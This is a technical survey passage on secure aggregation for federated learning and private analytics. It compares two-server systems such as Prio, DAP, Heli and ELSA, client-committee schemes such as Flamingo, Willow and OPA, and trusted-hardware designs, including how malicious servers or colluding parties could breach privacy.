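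Prio's servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per client, however long the input is. With five servers in America and Europe, Prio handled submissions 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy protection. Conventional zero-knowledge proofs were 267 times slower than the same unprotected system.

Prio's original proofs suit surveys and usage statistics much better than model updates. A 2012 phone needed about a second to prepare 1,000 four-bit numbers. At that rate, ten million would take about three hours. Prio also turns each bit into an 87-bit number, so with the proof included, a 20-megabyte update of ten million 16-bit entries would grow to about 5 gigabytes.

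### What one malicious server can do

As long as one server is honest, the other learns only the total, even if it is malicious and colludes with any number of clients. But a malicious server can change the result without being detected. If server A announces 66 instead of 65, the result becomes 18. If it waits until server B has announced 52, it can choose the result. For example, it can announce 98 to make the sum 150, which reduces to 50.

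In federated learning, this could also become a privacy problem. The total determines the next model, so server A could cause every client to receive an altered model designed to expose training data. Having both servers commit to their totals in advance would not help much, because honest updates usually change the model only slightly and A could add the change it wants to its own total before committing.

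Server A can also sabotage the check on an honest client's proof so that server B rejects the input. If server A does this to every honest client except client 2 and fills the round with fake clients, the total reveals client 2's input. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that the servers wait for enough registered clients before publishing, which again requires a reliable directory.

They chose not to protect correctness against malicious servers, because doing so weakens privacy. If $s$ servers can produce the right result despite $k$ faulty ones, they can protect privacy against at most $s - k - 1$ malicious servers. For two servers and one fault, that is zero, because if server A can produce the right total without B's cooperation, it must hold enough information to read the inputs by itself. Detecting a false total is easier than correcting it. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers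 with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* lets clients detect one with two servers, but only if no client colludes with either server.

### Who ran the servers for exposure notifications

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google phones could warn their owners about contact with an infected person. Health authorities wanted to know how many warnings people received without learning who received them. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes the Prio system that Apple and Google built for this with the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the research corporation MITRE, and the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

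The work was divided as follows:

1. The phone turned its data into a list of yes-or-no values, randomly flipped a few of them, and split the list into two shares. It encrypted one share for ISRG and the other for NIH.
2. Apple or Google, depending on the phone, received both encrypted shares. It checked that they came from a genuine device, removed the internet address and passed them on.
3. ISRG and NIH checked the proofs and added up their shares.
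4. MITRE combined the two totals for the health authorities.

ISRG reports that it aggregated more than two billion device metrics, with the system in use in eleven US states and Washington, D.C.

Different organisations held the shares, and their servers ran on different clouds, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The other separations were weaker. Both operators were American, so the US government had authority over both, and one was part of it. ISRG had to make its aggregation software portable to both clouds, which suggests that the two servers ran the same code and would have shared any flaw in it. Apple controlled the authority that certified the encryption keys, so privacy also depended on that authority not certifying false ones. Geoghegan's account does not mention a contract forbidding the operators to share data. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics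 (ENPA)* (2021), the system's white paper, requires independent operators and assumes that they will not collude.

The random flips would not have helped much if the operators had colluded. Each phone flipped a value with a probability of about 1 in 3,000, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 8$. Hiding each report in a sum over a million phones lowered $\varepsilon$ to less than 0.23, with $\delta$ at one in a million. But by pooling their shares, ISRG and NIH could have read every report almost exactly, though they would still have needed Apple or Google to tell them which phone each one came from.

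### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol

ISRG went on to develop Divvi Up, a service that runs such servers for others. With Mozilla and Cloudflare, it also took the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies the resulting protocol, known as DAP. The working group had planned to submit DAP for approval as a standard in December 2023, but version 20, dated 21 October 2026, is still a draft. The group has reached consensus on the text, which is now waiting for a formal write-up and for another document that it relies on.

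In DAP, clients upload both encrypted shares to one server, the leader, which forwards one of them to the other server, the helper. The servers may count each report only once and release each batch's total only once, and they may not release a total for a batch below an agreed size. These rules prevent the servers from getting two overlapping totals and subtracting one from the other.

The minimum batch size is a number of reports, which may be larger than the number of clients who sent them. In one mode, the leader chooses which reports go into a batch, so it could fill a batch with reports from a single client. The helper never communicates with clients directly, so it can't detect this unless each report carries some proof of identity. DAP leaves such proofs optional because many apps have no user accounts to base them on.

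DAP makes it easier to keep the two servers separate. Operators can write their own software from a common specification, which *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024) gives as a reason for having one. Clients also encrypt their shares together with the details of the task, so a leader cannot tell the helper that the minimum batch size is smaller than the clients believe. An app could show its user which organisations run the servers and ask for consent before uploading anything.

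### Apple's proposal for private federated learning

Researchers at Apple want the servers not to know who took part. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, combine Prio with random sampling. If a round includes each client with probability $\gamma$ and nobody can tell which ones it included, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ improves to

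$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + \gamma\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right) .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a sample of one client in a thousand, $\varepsilon'$ is about 0.0017. Talwar and colleagues calculate that over a typical training project, hidden sampling can reduce the total $\varepsilon$ from about 100 to about 1. The pairwise masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues can't hide the sample, because the server and the clients need a list of participants.

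In the proposed system, each device decides at random whether to take part. If it does, it sends its shares through an anonymising service that hides its identity from the servers. It also attaches an anonymous token that proves the device is genuine and limits how often it can contribute.

The proposal therefore replaces a single trusted server with several parties that must each be trusted. The two servers must not collude, the anonymising service must not tell the servers who sent what, and whoever issues the tokens must not give them to fake clients. Apple is also involved in the standard. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP* (Wang and Patton, 2026), a companion draft from Apple and Cloudflare, describes how the parties can agree on a DAP task's settings.

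### How safe is it to assume that the servers won't collude?

Collusion between the servers leaves no trace. If server B sends its 42 to server A outside the protocol, A adds its own 63 and gets 5. The clients receive the same messages as before, the total is still 17, and every proof is valid. By contrast, a single server that attacks the masking protocol has to send false dropout lists or doctored models, which clients have some chance of noticing.

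The servers need to exchange very little data to collude. In the exposure-notification system, one of each phone's two shares was a 32-byte seed. With the same compression, the operator of server B could expose a round of 1,000 model updates by giving server A 32 kilobytes of seeds, no matter how large the model is. If both servers keep their shares, a merger or a court order could also expose old updates years later. Deleting the shares after each round prevents this, but clients can't check that the servers have deleted them.

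Privacy can also fail without deliberate collusion if the servers share a cloud provider or a country. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both servers store their shares unencrypted with the same cloud provider, the provider can combine them. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest placing the servers in different countries, so that police who seize one still can't read any of the data. The exposure-notification system used two clouds in the same country.

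Payment also links the two operators. *Heli* (Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues) reports that Divvi Up is the only organisation that currently offers to run the second server for others, and that it charges for this. The company that collects the data thus chooses and pays the operator that is supposed to keep it honest, much as companies pay their own auditors. ISRG, which runs Divvi Up, has a strong reason to resist pressure from a customer, because it also runs Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority whose value depends on trust. That reason wouldn't apply to a subsidiary or a small contractor.

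*Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* argues that two non-colluding servers may be unrealistic in most applications. That seems fair for an app developer who has to find and pay a partner. It is less convincing for hospitals or banks, which can run the servers themselves. Privacy requires only one honest server, so a hospital that runs one doesn't have to trust anyone else to keep its shares apart. If five hospitals each ran one of five servers, they could all have this assurance, though any one of them could falsify the total.

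Two servers still protect phone users better than one, because a single dishonest company or break-in is no longer enough to expose their updates. How much better depends on who runs the servers, and users have to take that on trust.

### Heli: a second server that does almost no work

In Prio, both servers have to process every client's data, which makes the second one expensive to run. Heli, a system by Lehmkuhl and colleagues, gives nearly all the work to a heavy server, which the app's developer would run. The other, light server is cheap enough that a non-profit could offer it to thousands of apps for free.

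The design brings back the key dealer, a role now played by the light server, which gives each client a secret key at registration and keeps the sum of the keys. Clients encrypt their inputs as in the private stream aggregation scheme by Shi and colleagues, and send them only to the heavy server. The heavy server combines the ciphertexts into one and sends it to the light server, which uses the sum of the keys to remove the masks.

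The heavy server can't get anything else decrypted. If it leaves out client 2 without reporting it, the masks don't cancel. The light server then searches for a small exponent, finds none and rejects the request, a check that ordinary homomorphic encryption doesn't provide.

If client 2 really is offline, the heavy server reports this, and the light server leaves that client's key out of the sum. The light server decrypts only one total per round, so the heavy server can't request totals both with and without client 2. The servers must agree in advance on how many missing clients to accept, and a malicious heavy server can always exclude that many. Like Prio, Heli protects privacy but not correctness if one server is malicious.

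Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared the cost with that of Prio and Whisper, a more recent two-server system. The figures are in US cents per round on Amazon's cloud, for ten million clients, 10 percent of them offline. Each client submits one or more yes-or-no values.

| Values per client | Prio, both servers | Whisper, both servers | Heli, heavy server | Heli, light server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.9 | 80 | 0.000014 |
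| 32 | 31 | 6.1 | 113 | 0.000025 |
| 128 | 48 | 12 | 323 | 0.000057 |

Registering the ten million clients adds a one-time cost of 32 cents for the light server. Heli is more expensive overall, but the developer bears nearly all of the cost. That removes a practical obstacle to finding an independent operator, and the developer may not need to pay one.

However, collusion would do more damage than in Prio. The light server derives all the clients' keys from one short master key, and with that key the heavy server could decrypt every input it had ever stored. If Prio's servers delete their shares after each round, later collusion can't expose inputs from earlier rounds.

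Heli is also unsuitable for large models. For 128 values, a client needed 34 milliseconds and uploaded 25 kilobytes, compared with 0.3 milliseconds and 3 kilobytes in Prio. At the same rate, a client would need 45 minutes and upload almost 2 gigabytes for an update with ten million entries, even if every entry were a single bit.

### ELSA: two servers for model updates

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-server system designed specifically for federated learning. Its main check limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the limit is 10, the update (3, 4) passes because its length is 5. If a malicious client multiplies that update by ten to gain more influence, the servers reject the result, (30, 40), because its length is 50.

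Clients send the servers shares of each entry's binary digits. Three binary digits can't represent a number above 7, so the number of digits limits the size of each entry without any proof. The servers then convert the digits into ordinary shares and calculate the length of the update. Both steps use up matching sets of random numbers, which are slow for two servers to produce together. In ELSA, each client produces them for its own update, and the servers run a quick test to catch clients that supply bad ones.

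The client can also help to detect a malicious server. It knows the random numbers, so it can work out which messages the servers should exchange while they process its update. It sends them a short digest of those messages, and an honest server stops if the other server's messages don't match. Compared with a version that assumes honest-but-curious servers, this check adds 7 to 25 percent to the running time and almost nothing to the communication.

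Rathee and colleagues found that ELSA's total running time was six to eight times shorter than Prio's. ELSA was also 146 to 305 times faster than RoFL, a single-server system in which clients prove the size of their updates with zero-knowledge proofs. Clients upload less in ELSA than in either of the other systems and send only a single message. Dropouts don't slow down the servers.

The digest covers the processing of individual updates but not the final addition, so a malicious server can still falsify the sum. Rathee and colleagues point out that such an error doesn't depend on any one client's update and therefore reveals nothing about it. That holds within a round, but the false sum can still produce an altered model for the next one. However, having two servers makes it harder to send different models to different clients. In ELSA, both servers send out the current model, so a client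 could compare the two copies and refuse to train if they differ.

*ScionFL* (2022) points out that ELSA judges each update separately, by its length, so it can't use defences that compare updates, such as taking the median. It can therefore miss attacks like Min-Max, in which malicious clients keep their updates within the normal spread of the honest ones.

*Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, is a successor with multiple aggregators, designed to keep the result correct even if some of them are malicious. Under the trade-off that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe, a system needs at least three servers to both produce the right result despite one malicious server and keep the updates private from that server.

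## Small committees of clients that help decrypt

A two-server system needs a second organisation that is independent, willing and affordable. A committee of clients can replace that organisation. Perhaps a hundred phones jointly hold what the server needs to decrypt the total, and the other clients each send one message and leave.

Sending only one message matters because phones are rarely available at the same time. Bell-Clark and colleagues give the example of a service that ten suitable clients contact every second. Gathering 10,000 clients takes more than 15 minutes, and by then some of the early ones have gone offline. Ordinary pairwise masking requires clients to wait because they can't compute their masks until they know their partners.

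### Flamingo: a committee that removes masks

Flamingo, by Ma and colleagues, keeps the pairwise masks but removes the wait. Clients register their keys in a public directory before training starts. Public randomness then determines who takes part in each round and which pairs share masks, so each client can work out both by itself and derive fresh masks from its permanent keys.

Each client sends the server its masked update and encrypted information about the masks. A small group of randomly chosen clients, the decryptors, helps the server remove the masks. As in the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, the decryptors never reveal both kinds of mask for the same client.

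Flamingo needs only one setup for all of training. Including that setup, it computed ten consecutive sums in a third of the time SecAgg+ needed. Training a network on a large collection of handwritten characters took about 40 minutes instead of 3.5 hours.

The decryptors' work grows with the number of clients in the round, because they have to process something for each one. Clients also have to register in advance, and a large share of those selected must be online when their round begins. Ma and colleagues left support for clients that join during training as an open problem.

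### Willow: adding up the keys as well as the updates

In Willow, which Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google presented at CRYPTO 2025, each client encrypts its update with a fresh key of its own instead of being paired with other clients. Adding the ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the updates under the sum of the keys.

In a toy version modulo 10,000, everyone uses the public number 4321. A client with input $x$ picks a small secret key $k$ and a small error $e$, and sends

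$$c = x + 4321\,k + 100\,e .$$

The three clients might produce these values:

| Client | $x$ | $k$ | $e$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8745 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 7189 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3072 |
| Sum | 17 | 9 | 1 | 9006 |

The server sees only the last column. If the committee tells it that the keys add up to 9, it computes 9006 − 9 × 4321 = −29,883, which is 117 modulo 10,000. The last two digits, 17, are the sum. The server can't use the 9 to decrypt any single client's ciphertext.

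In practice, a key is a list of 2,048 to 16,384 small numbers. It can cover an update of any length because each part of the update uses a different public multiplier. The committee handles only keys, so its work doesn't depend on the size of the model.

Bell-Clark and colleagues proved that the sum of the keys doesn't reveal anything about the individual keys, provided that clients draw their keys and errors from somewhat wider distributions than ordinary encryption requires. The proof rests on a standard assumption about lattice problems. It also let them use smaller keys than *ACORN* does, reducing communication by up to half.

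### From key setup to decryption

Before any client reports, the committee members add their public keys to form a joint key, as in threshold homomorphic encryption. Each member also splits its secret key into shares for the others, in case that member is absent later.

A member must prove that it knows the secret key for the public key it submits. Otherwise, a corrupt member could wait to see everyone else's public keys before choosing its own. If the others' keys added up to 30 and it knew the secret key for 50, it could submit 20, making the joint public key 50, and decrypt everything alone.

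A client then sends one message containing its encrypted update, its key encrypted for the committee, and a zero-knowledge proof that it knows this key. The proof prevents a similar trick. Without it, a corrupt fourth client that sees the encrypted keys of clients 1 and 3 could negate both ciphertexts and add them to make an encryption of −5, while knowing neither key. The four keys would then add up to 2 + 4 + 3 − 5 = 4, which is client 2's key. If the server shared what it receives with the attacker, they could compute 7189 − 4 × 4321 = −10,095, or 9905 modulo 10,000, and the last two digits would give client 2's input, 5.

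Aggregation needs no coordination. The server checks each proof, then adds the encrypted update to one running total and the encrypted key to another. It can do this for a week if necessary, and it sends the encrypted sum of the keys to the committee only when it has finished.

A malicious server could send client 2's encrypted key instead of the sum, or count one client many times. Willow's version for malicious servers adds verifiers, who check the server's work before the committee decrypts anything. The server builds a tree with one leaf per client. Each leaf holds a short commitment to the client's encrypted key and the client's proof, which is tied to an identity number. Every parent is the sum of its two children. With keys of 2, 4, 3 and 6, the parents would stand for 6 and 9 and the root for 15, although the verifiers see only commitments. They check the proofs and the additions,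 make sure that no identity number appears twice, and then sign the result.

To decrypt the sum, each committee member computes a partial decryption with smudging noise. Members first send their results in encrypted form and reveal them only after the server has collected them, so a corrupt member can't see the total before deciding whether to sabotage the round. If a member is missing, the others send the server their shares of that member's secret key, and the server computes the missing partial decryption itself.

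### How many members can be corrupt or absent

In Willow, fewer than half of the committee may be corrupt. If decryption requires $t$ of the $c$ members, the sum stays protected against a server that colludes with up to $t-1$ of them, and up to $c-t$ can be absent. With 100 members and a threshold of 50, up to 49 members can be corrupt without exposing the sum, and up to 50 can be absent without preventing decryption. Bell-Clark and colleagues' formula would allow 52 absences here, but the remaining 48 members would be too few to decrypt.

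Any number of clients outside the committee may be corrupt. Fewer than half of the verifiers may be corrupt, the same limit as for the committee. If the same people serve as both committee members and verifiers, the corrupt fractions for the two roles must add up to less than half. A single corrupt committee member can still stop a round by sending a false result.

The committee and the verifiers need a public key directory, but the clients don't. A list of a hundred members is much easier to check than a list of millions of phones. The committee could even be a single second server, which would do far less work than in Prio.

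Without a directory of clients, however, a malicious server can isolate a victim among fake clients while every proof remains valid. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose differential privacy to limit the damage. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, describes such attacks as a continuing problem for cryptographic secure aggregation.

### What Willow costs

The time to encrypt and the size of the upload depend on the length of the update:

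| Entries in the update | Encryption | Upload per client | Server's addition per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 ms | 53 KB | 0.02 ms |
| 100,000 | 8.5 ms | 494 KB | 0.04 ms |
| 10 million | 260 ms | 38 MB | 3.3 ms |

Ten million unprotected 16-bit entries take up 20 megabytes, so the protection nearly doubles the upload. (Bell-Clark and colleagues elsewhere put the upload at about 10 megabytes, which can't be right.) A committee member transfers 124 kilobytes.

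Proofs take up most of the computing time. A client needs up to 1.8 seconds to make one but can do so before it has any data. The server needs up to 0.4 seconds to check one, while Flamingo's server spends about 2.5 milliseconds on each client in total. For a million clients, the checks take 113 processor-hours, which cost less than 50 cents at 2024 cloud prices. The estimate doesn't include network traffic, which would come to about 40 terabytes if each update had ten million entries.

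Verification is a bigger problem, because the verifiers are supposed to be phones. The tree is about 1.5 kilobytes per client, or 1.5 gigabytes for a million clients. If 1,000 verifiers work in 20 groups of 50, and each group checks a twentieth of the tree, every verifier downloads 75 megabytes and, at the measured speed, spends more than five and a half hours checking proofs. Batch checking would be faster, but Bell-Clark and colleagues had not implemented it.

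They also describe a cheaper method for a server that has a reputation to lose. Verifiers check random parts of the tree. If they make $s$ checks of $w$ leaves each in a tree with $n$ leaves, a server that cheats at one leaf escapes with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{w}{n}\right)^s \le e^{-ws/n} .$$

To catch it 90 percent of the time, honest verifiers together have to make 2.3 checks for every leaf in the tree. With a million clients and 1,000 honest verifiers, each verifier makes 2,300 checks, which takes about 16 minutes.

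### WillowFold: one short proof for millions of clients

*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of Willow's designers, removes most of this work. It uses proof-carrying data, in which each step of a long calculation comes with a proof that this step and all the earlier ones were correct. The server updates the proof each time it adds a client, so the committee has to check only the final proof.

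The committee's workload grows with the logarithm of the number of clients instead of in proportion to it. In a test with 8 million clients, the proof took up less than 60 kilobytes and checking it took less than a second. The server stores a 4-byte identity number for each client instead of 1.5 kilobytes. For 8 million clients, that is 32 megabytes, while Willow's tree would take up about 12 gigabytes.

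Hafezi and colleagues also found a gap in Willow's security proof, though not a demonstrated attack. The security proof relied on clients' zero-knowledge proofs to rule out the trick with the negated keys. But an attacker who sees honest clients' proofs might be able to turn them into a valid proof for a key it doesn't know. The clients' proofs therefore need a stronger property called simulation extractability, which means that even someone who has seen many valid proofs can't make a new one without knowing the secret. Hafezi and colleagues proved that their own proof system has this property.

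### OPA: a committee that speaks once

Willow's committee must set up its keys and then take part in two rounds of decryption, or three to protect against a malicious server. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) needs no setup, and its committee members, like its clients, send only one message per sum.

As in Willow, each client hides its update with a key, and the keys can be added together. But the client splits its key into shares for the individual committee members instead of encrypting it for the committee as a whole. Suppose there are three members, any two of whom are enough to recover the sum of the keys. Client 1 hides its key, 2, in the line $2 + 6x$, client 2 hides 4 in $4 + x$, and client 3 hides 3 in $3 + 5x$. Member 1 receives the values at $x = 1$, which are 8, 5 and 8, and sends the server only their sum, 21. Member 2 receives the values at $x = 2$, which are 14,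 6 and 13, and sends 33. The line through $(1, 21)$ and $(2, 33)$ is $9 + 12x$, so the server learns that the keys add up to 9.

The members keep nothing after a round, so every round can have a new committee. Clients attach the round number and the current model to their encrypted shares, which stops a malicious server from asking for help with the same shares again. Members who compared these attachments would also notice if clients had received different models.

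The next table compares the three designs when the server is honest but curious, with $n$ clients, $c$ committee members and updates of $d$ entries. The growth rates for Flamingo and Willow come from Bell-Clark and colleagues. The growth rates for OPA and the number of rounds for Flamingo come from Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou.

| | Flamingo | Willow | OPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup rounds | 4 | 1, committee only | 0 |
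| Rounds per sum | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Client's computation | $c + d \log n$ | $d \log n$ | $d + c$ |
| Committee member's computation | $c^2 + n$ | $c + \log n$ | $\log n$ |
| Server's computation | $c + nd \log n$ | $nd \log n$ | $nd + c \log c$ |
| Limit for the committee | Corrupt and absent together below 1/3 | Corrupt below 1/2 | Corrupt and absent together below 1/3 |

The two papers count costs slightly differently, so the missing $\log n$ in OPA's client and server costs is not necessarily a saving.

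The table's figure for OPA's committee members looks too low. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou have each client send shares to $m$ of the committee's $m \log n$ members. With 1,000 clients, the logarithm to base 2 is about 10, so each member receives shares from about a tenth of the clients, or 100, whereas the table implies about 10. Hafezi and colleagues likewise count OPA among the protocols in which the committee's total work grows in proportion to the number of clients.

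OPA's server needs 0.31 seconds of computation for 1,000 clients. Willow's server takes 0.4 seconds per client, so it would need almost seven minutes, nearly all of it to check proofs. But OPA's clients upload more because they send separate shares to the committee members. With 20,000 clients, each OPA client uploads 2.36 megabytes for an update of 50,000 entries. Based on Willow's parameters, each of its clients would upload about 0.57 megabytes for twice as many entries, with 100,000 clients.

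Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also object that Willow lets the server learn the secret keys of absent committee members. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest reusing a committee's keys to reduce setup, but this leak limits how long the keys can be reused. If each of 100 members independently misses 5 percent of rounds, there is about a 37 percent chance that every member has missed at least one round after 90 rounds. The server would then hold all the secret keys and could decrypt every update that clients had sent to that committee, even if no member was corrupt. The committee would therefore need new keys well before 90 rounds.

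Flower, which makes a general-purpose, open-source federated learning framework of the same name, reports that the framework now includes one of these designs, the one-shot scheme from JPMorgan, where OPA's designers work. The team tested it on credit card fraud data with only ten clients, so a committee would include nearly all of them.

### DisAgg: a committee that does the adding

In *DisAgg*, the committee members, called aggregators, add up the updates themselves. They work on shares of each update, as Prio's servers do, but some aggregators can be absent.

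Clients don't need to generate long masks, which saves a lot of computation. The full paper reports that *DisAgg* was at least three times as fast as OPA with 10,000 or more clients, updates of at least 10,000 entries and 5G connections. The conference abstract gives a lower figure, at least 1.9 times, in tests with up to 50,000 clients.

*DisAgg*'s speed depends on the aggregators' connections, because the data each one receives grows with both the number of clients and the length of the update. If shares were as long as updates, each aggregator would download 40 gigabytes for 1,000 clients with 40-megabyte updates. Packing 100 entries into each share reduces this to 400 megabytes, but the server then needs answers from at least 100 more aggregators than the number that may collude. By comparison, a committee member in Willow would transfer about 124 kilobytes. *DisAgg* also protects only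 against an honest-but-curious server and a limited fraction of colluding clients.

### The odds of a corrupt committee

All these designs assume that enough committee members are honest. If a lottery picks the members from a large population, this is a matter of probability. When a fraction $p$ of all clients is corrupt, the chance that at least half of a committee of $c$ is corrupt is

$$\sum_{k \ge c/2} \binom{c}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{c-k} .$$

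For three committee sizes, this gives:

| Committee size | 10% of clients corrupt | 20% corrupt | 30% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 610 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 7 |
| 30 | 1 in 28 million | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 59 |
| 100 | Less than 1 in $10^{23}$ | 1 in 47 billion | 1 in 45,000 |

A committee of 100, the size that Bell-Clark and colleagues used in their experiments, is therefore very safe unless a large share of all clients is corrupt. The risk adds up when every round has a new committee. If each committee has a 1 in 45,000 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad committee in 1,000 rounds is about 2 percent. A permanent committee is drawn only once, but if it is bad, it exposes every round. Its members are also known for longer, so an attacker has more time to bribe them or break into their phones. Flamingo and OPA exclude such attacks by assuming that the attacker chooses its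 victims before the protocol starts.

The one-third limit in Flamingo and OPA is much harder to meet. If 10 of 100 members are absent, no more than 23 may be corrupt. When 20 percent of all clients are corrupt, a random committee of 100 has more than 23 corrupt members almost one time in five. A committee of 1,000 with the same proportions exceeds the limit about one time in 200. The guarantee no longer holds above the limit, although an attack may still fail.

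### Why the server must not choose the committee

The odds against a corrupt committee hold only if the server doesn't pick the members. If the server controls 10,000 of a million phones, the chance that it controls at least half of a random committee of 100 is less than 1 in $10^{70}$. But if it picks the committee, it can appoint 100 of its own phones.

If nobody sees the draws, the server can cheat less blatantly by repeating them until one produces a corrupt committee. At odds of 1 in 45,000 and one draw per second, this would take about half a day. The server can also register so many fake clients that an honest draw produces a corrupt committee.

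Flamingo therefore bases the choice of committee on a randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers that nobody can predict or control. The internet company Cloudflare offers one. Anyone can apply the published number to the list of registered clients and check who should be on the committee. The list must be final before the number appears, or the server could create fake clients that would be selected. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou use the same method. Bell-Clark and colleagues don't specify how to choose the committee and require only that enough members be honest.

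The server can also exploit absent phones. If only one phone in ten is available, the lottery has to invite 1,000 to fill 100 places. If 20 percent of all clients are corrupt, about 200 of those invited will be too. A server that decides which replies arrived in time can ignore the honest phones and fill every place with corrupt ones. Designers can prevent this by basing the threshold on the number of phones invited instead of the number that reply. In this example, the threshold would have to be well above 200, so 100 replies would no longer be enough.

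### Google's system for Android SafetyCore

Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation, but their use remained limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds. In May 2026, it announced a one-message system that combines a client committee with trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes its use for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features such as protection from unwanted content. Google wants to measure how often the service's classifiers are right without seeing what people receive, so the system adds up statistics rather than model updates.

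Each phone encrypts its data and sends them in a single message. A program in a TEE adds the ciphertexts, and a small committee of phones helps decrypt the total, which includes noise for differential privacy. In Google's earlier TEE design, the hardware decrypted each phone's data before adding them. Here the TEE never decrypts individual data, so an attacker who breaks into it finds only encrypted contributions. The TEE also attests that it is running the published code, which makes it harder for Google to cheat in the aggregation.

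Gascón and Raykova don't name the protocol, but their description fits Willow, in which ciphertexts and keys can both be added together and a committee decrypts only the sum of the ciphertexts. They wrote Willow with three other people, whom they thank for their contributions.

It is not entirely clear whether the system was already running. Gascón and Raykova write that Google is using it with the SafetyCore team to improve classifiers, but also that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. This suggests the deployment was either at an early stage or about to begin. They don't give a start date or the number of phones.

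Gascón and Raykova also don't give the size of the committees, the threshold or the selection method, so readers can't calculate the odds of a corrupt committee. They say that phones serve "infrequently according to their availability". If Google's ordinary servers decide which phones count as available, Google could fill a committee with its own devices, and only the TEE would still protect individual data. Running the selection as published code inside the TEE would prevent this while the hardware is secure, but anyone who broke into the TEE could then also choose the committee.

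## Secure hardware in place of a trusted operator

A committee of phones works only if enough of its members are honest and online. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), a single server can decrypt and process everyone's data while its processor prevents the operator from seeing it. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate who runs a chip from who secures it. Clients must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that collects their data.

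In AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the TEEs most relevant here, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. The host software can start the machine, pause it and pass messages to it, but cannot read its memory. To prove which program is running, the hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The program can include its own public key in this signed statement, called an attestation, so that anyone who checks the signature knows which program holds the matching private key.

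Google has built several systems this way, following the design in *Confidential Federated Computations*. The first, described in Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, looks for common words that are not yet in Gboard's vocabulary. Lagzdin and Ramage's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes another, in which a language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app into topics, and only noisy counts leave the hardware. On 2 October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that trains Gboard's language models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the details in a paper of the same name.

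Phones in Google's system no longer compute gradients. They upload their encrypted training data, which for a keyboard means text that people have typed, and programs in TEEs do all the training. If the TEEs fail, an attacker gets the data directly and doesn't have to reconstruct it from an update. In Meta's Papaya system, phones compute the gradients and the TEEs only add them up.

### From the phone to the training program

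A key management service, which also runs in TEEs, creates the encryption keys and holds the private ones. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how it works. Training a model takes five steps:

1. Google publishes the key service's software and an access policy in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can quietly rewrite. The policy contains the training program, written in Python, and hashes of the software that may run it.
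2. A phone downloads a public key. It checks that the key comes from a TEE running the published key service, and that the log contains both the service and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them. It can then go offline.
4. When enough data have arrived, a TEE called the root asks for the decryption keys. The key service checks the root's attestation and releases the keys only if the hashes match the policy.
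5. The root runs the program and can share the work with other TEEs after checking their attestations. The program adds noise for differential privacy and releases the model.

The phone checks only the key service, which then checks the root, so training can start days after the phone goes offline. Google also can't switch programs after the upload, because the key service follows the policy attached to the data. A new policy applies only to new uploads.

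An auditor can't learn what a program does from its hash alone, so Google publishes the source code in a form that anyone can compile into a file with the same hash. Phones reject any policy that isn't in the log, called Rekor in the Recorder system, so Google can't show auditors a harmless policy while giving some phones a different one.

But the phones don't check whether a policy protects privacy. If Google logged a program that released everyone's text without noise, the phones' checks would still succeed, and somebody would have to read the program and report the problem. An auditor reading the example policy in Daly and colleagues' paper would find a line that stops the program if its privacy budget exceeds a fixed maximum.

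While the program runs, the operator can give it inputs that never appear in the log, such as settings and even private code that processes each user's data separately. Auditors can't read that code, but they can check that the public program limits each user's influence and adds noise whatever the private code does. Recorder's developers can therefore change the question they ask the language model at any time.

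The analytics system can automatically set how many categories one upload may count towards, using the 83rd percentile of a sample, but even this setting can leak data. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice's upload falls into one category or two could fill the rest of the sample with 82 fake uploads that fall into one and 17 that fall into two. In ascending order, the 83rd of the 100 values is then 1 if Alice's upload falls into one category and 2 if it falls into two. To prevent this, Cheu and colleagues add noise to the percentile as well.

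The key service deletes each key after a set time, which makes the uploads unreadable, but it has to rely on the operator's clock. If the operator sets the clock wrong, new keys look expired or not yet valid, and phones stop uploading. Cheu and colleagues still call the deletion "best-effort" because outsiders can't verify it. An operator that needed no more uploads could perhaps stop the clock to prevent the keys from being deleted.

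### Why the operator can't repeat a round

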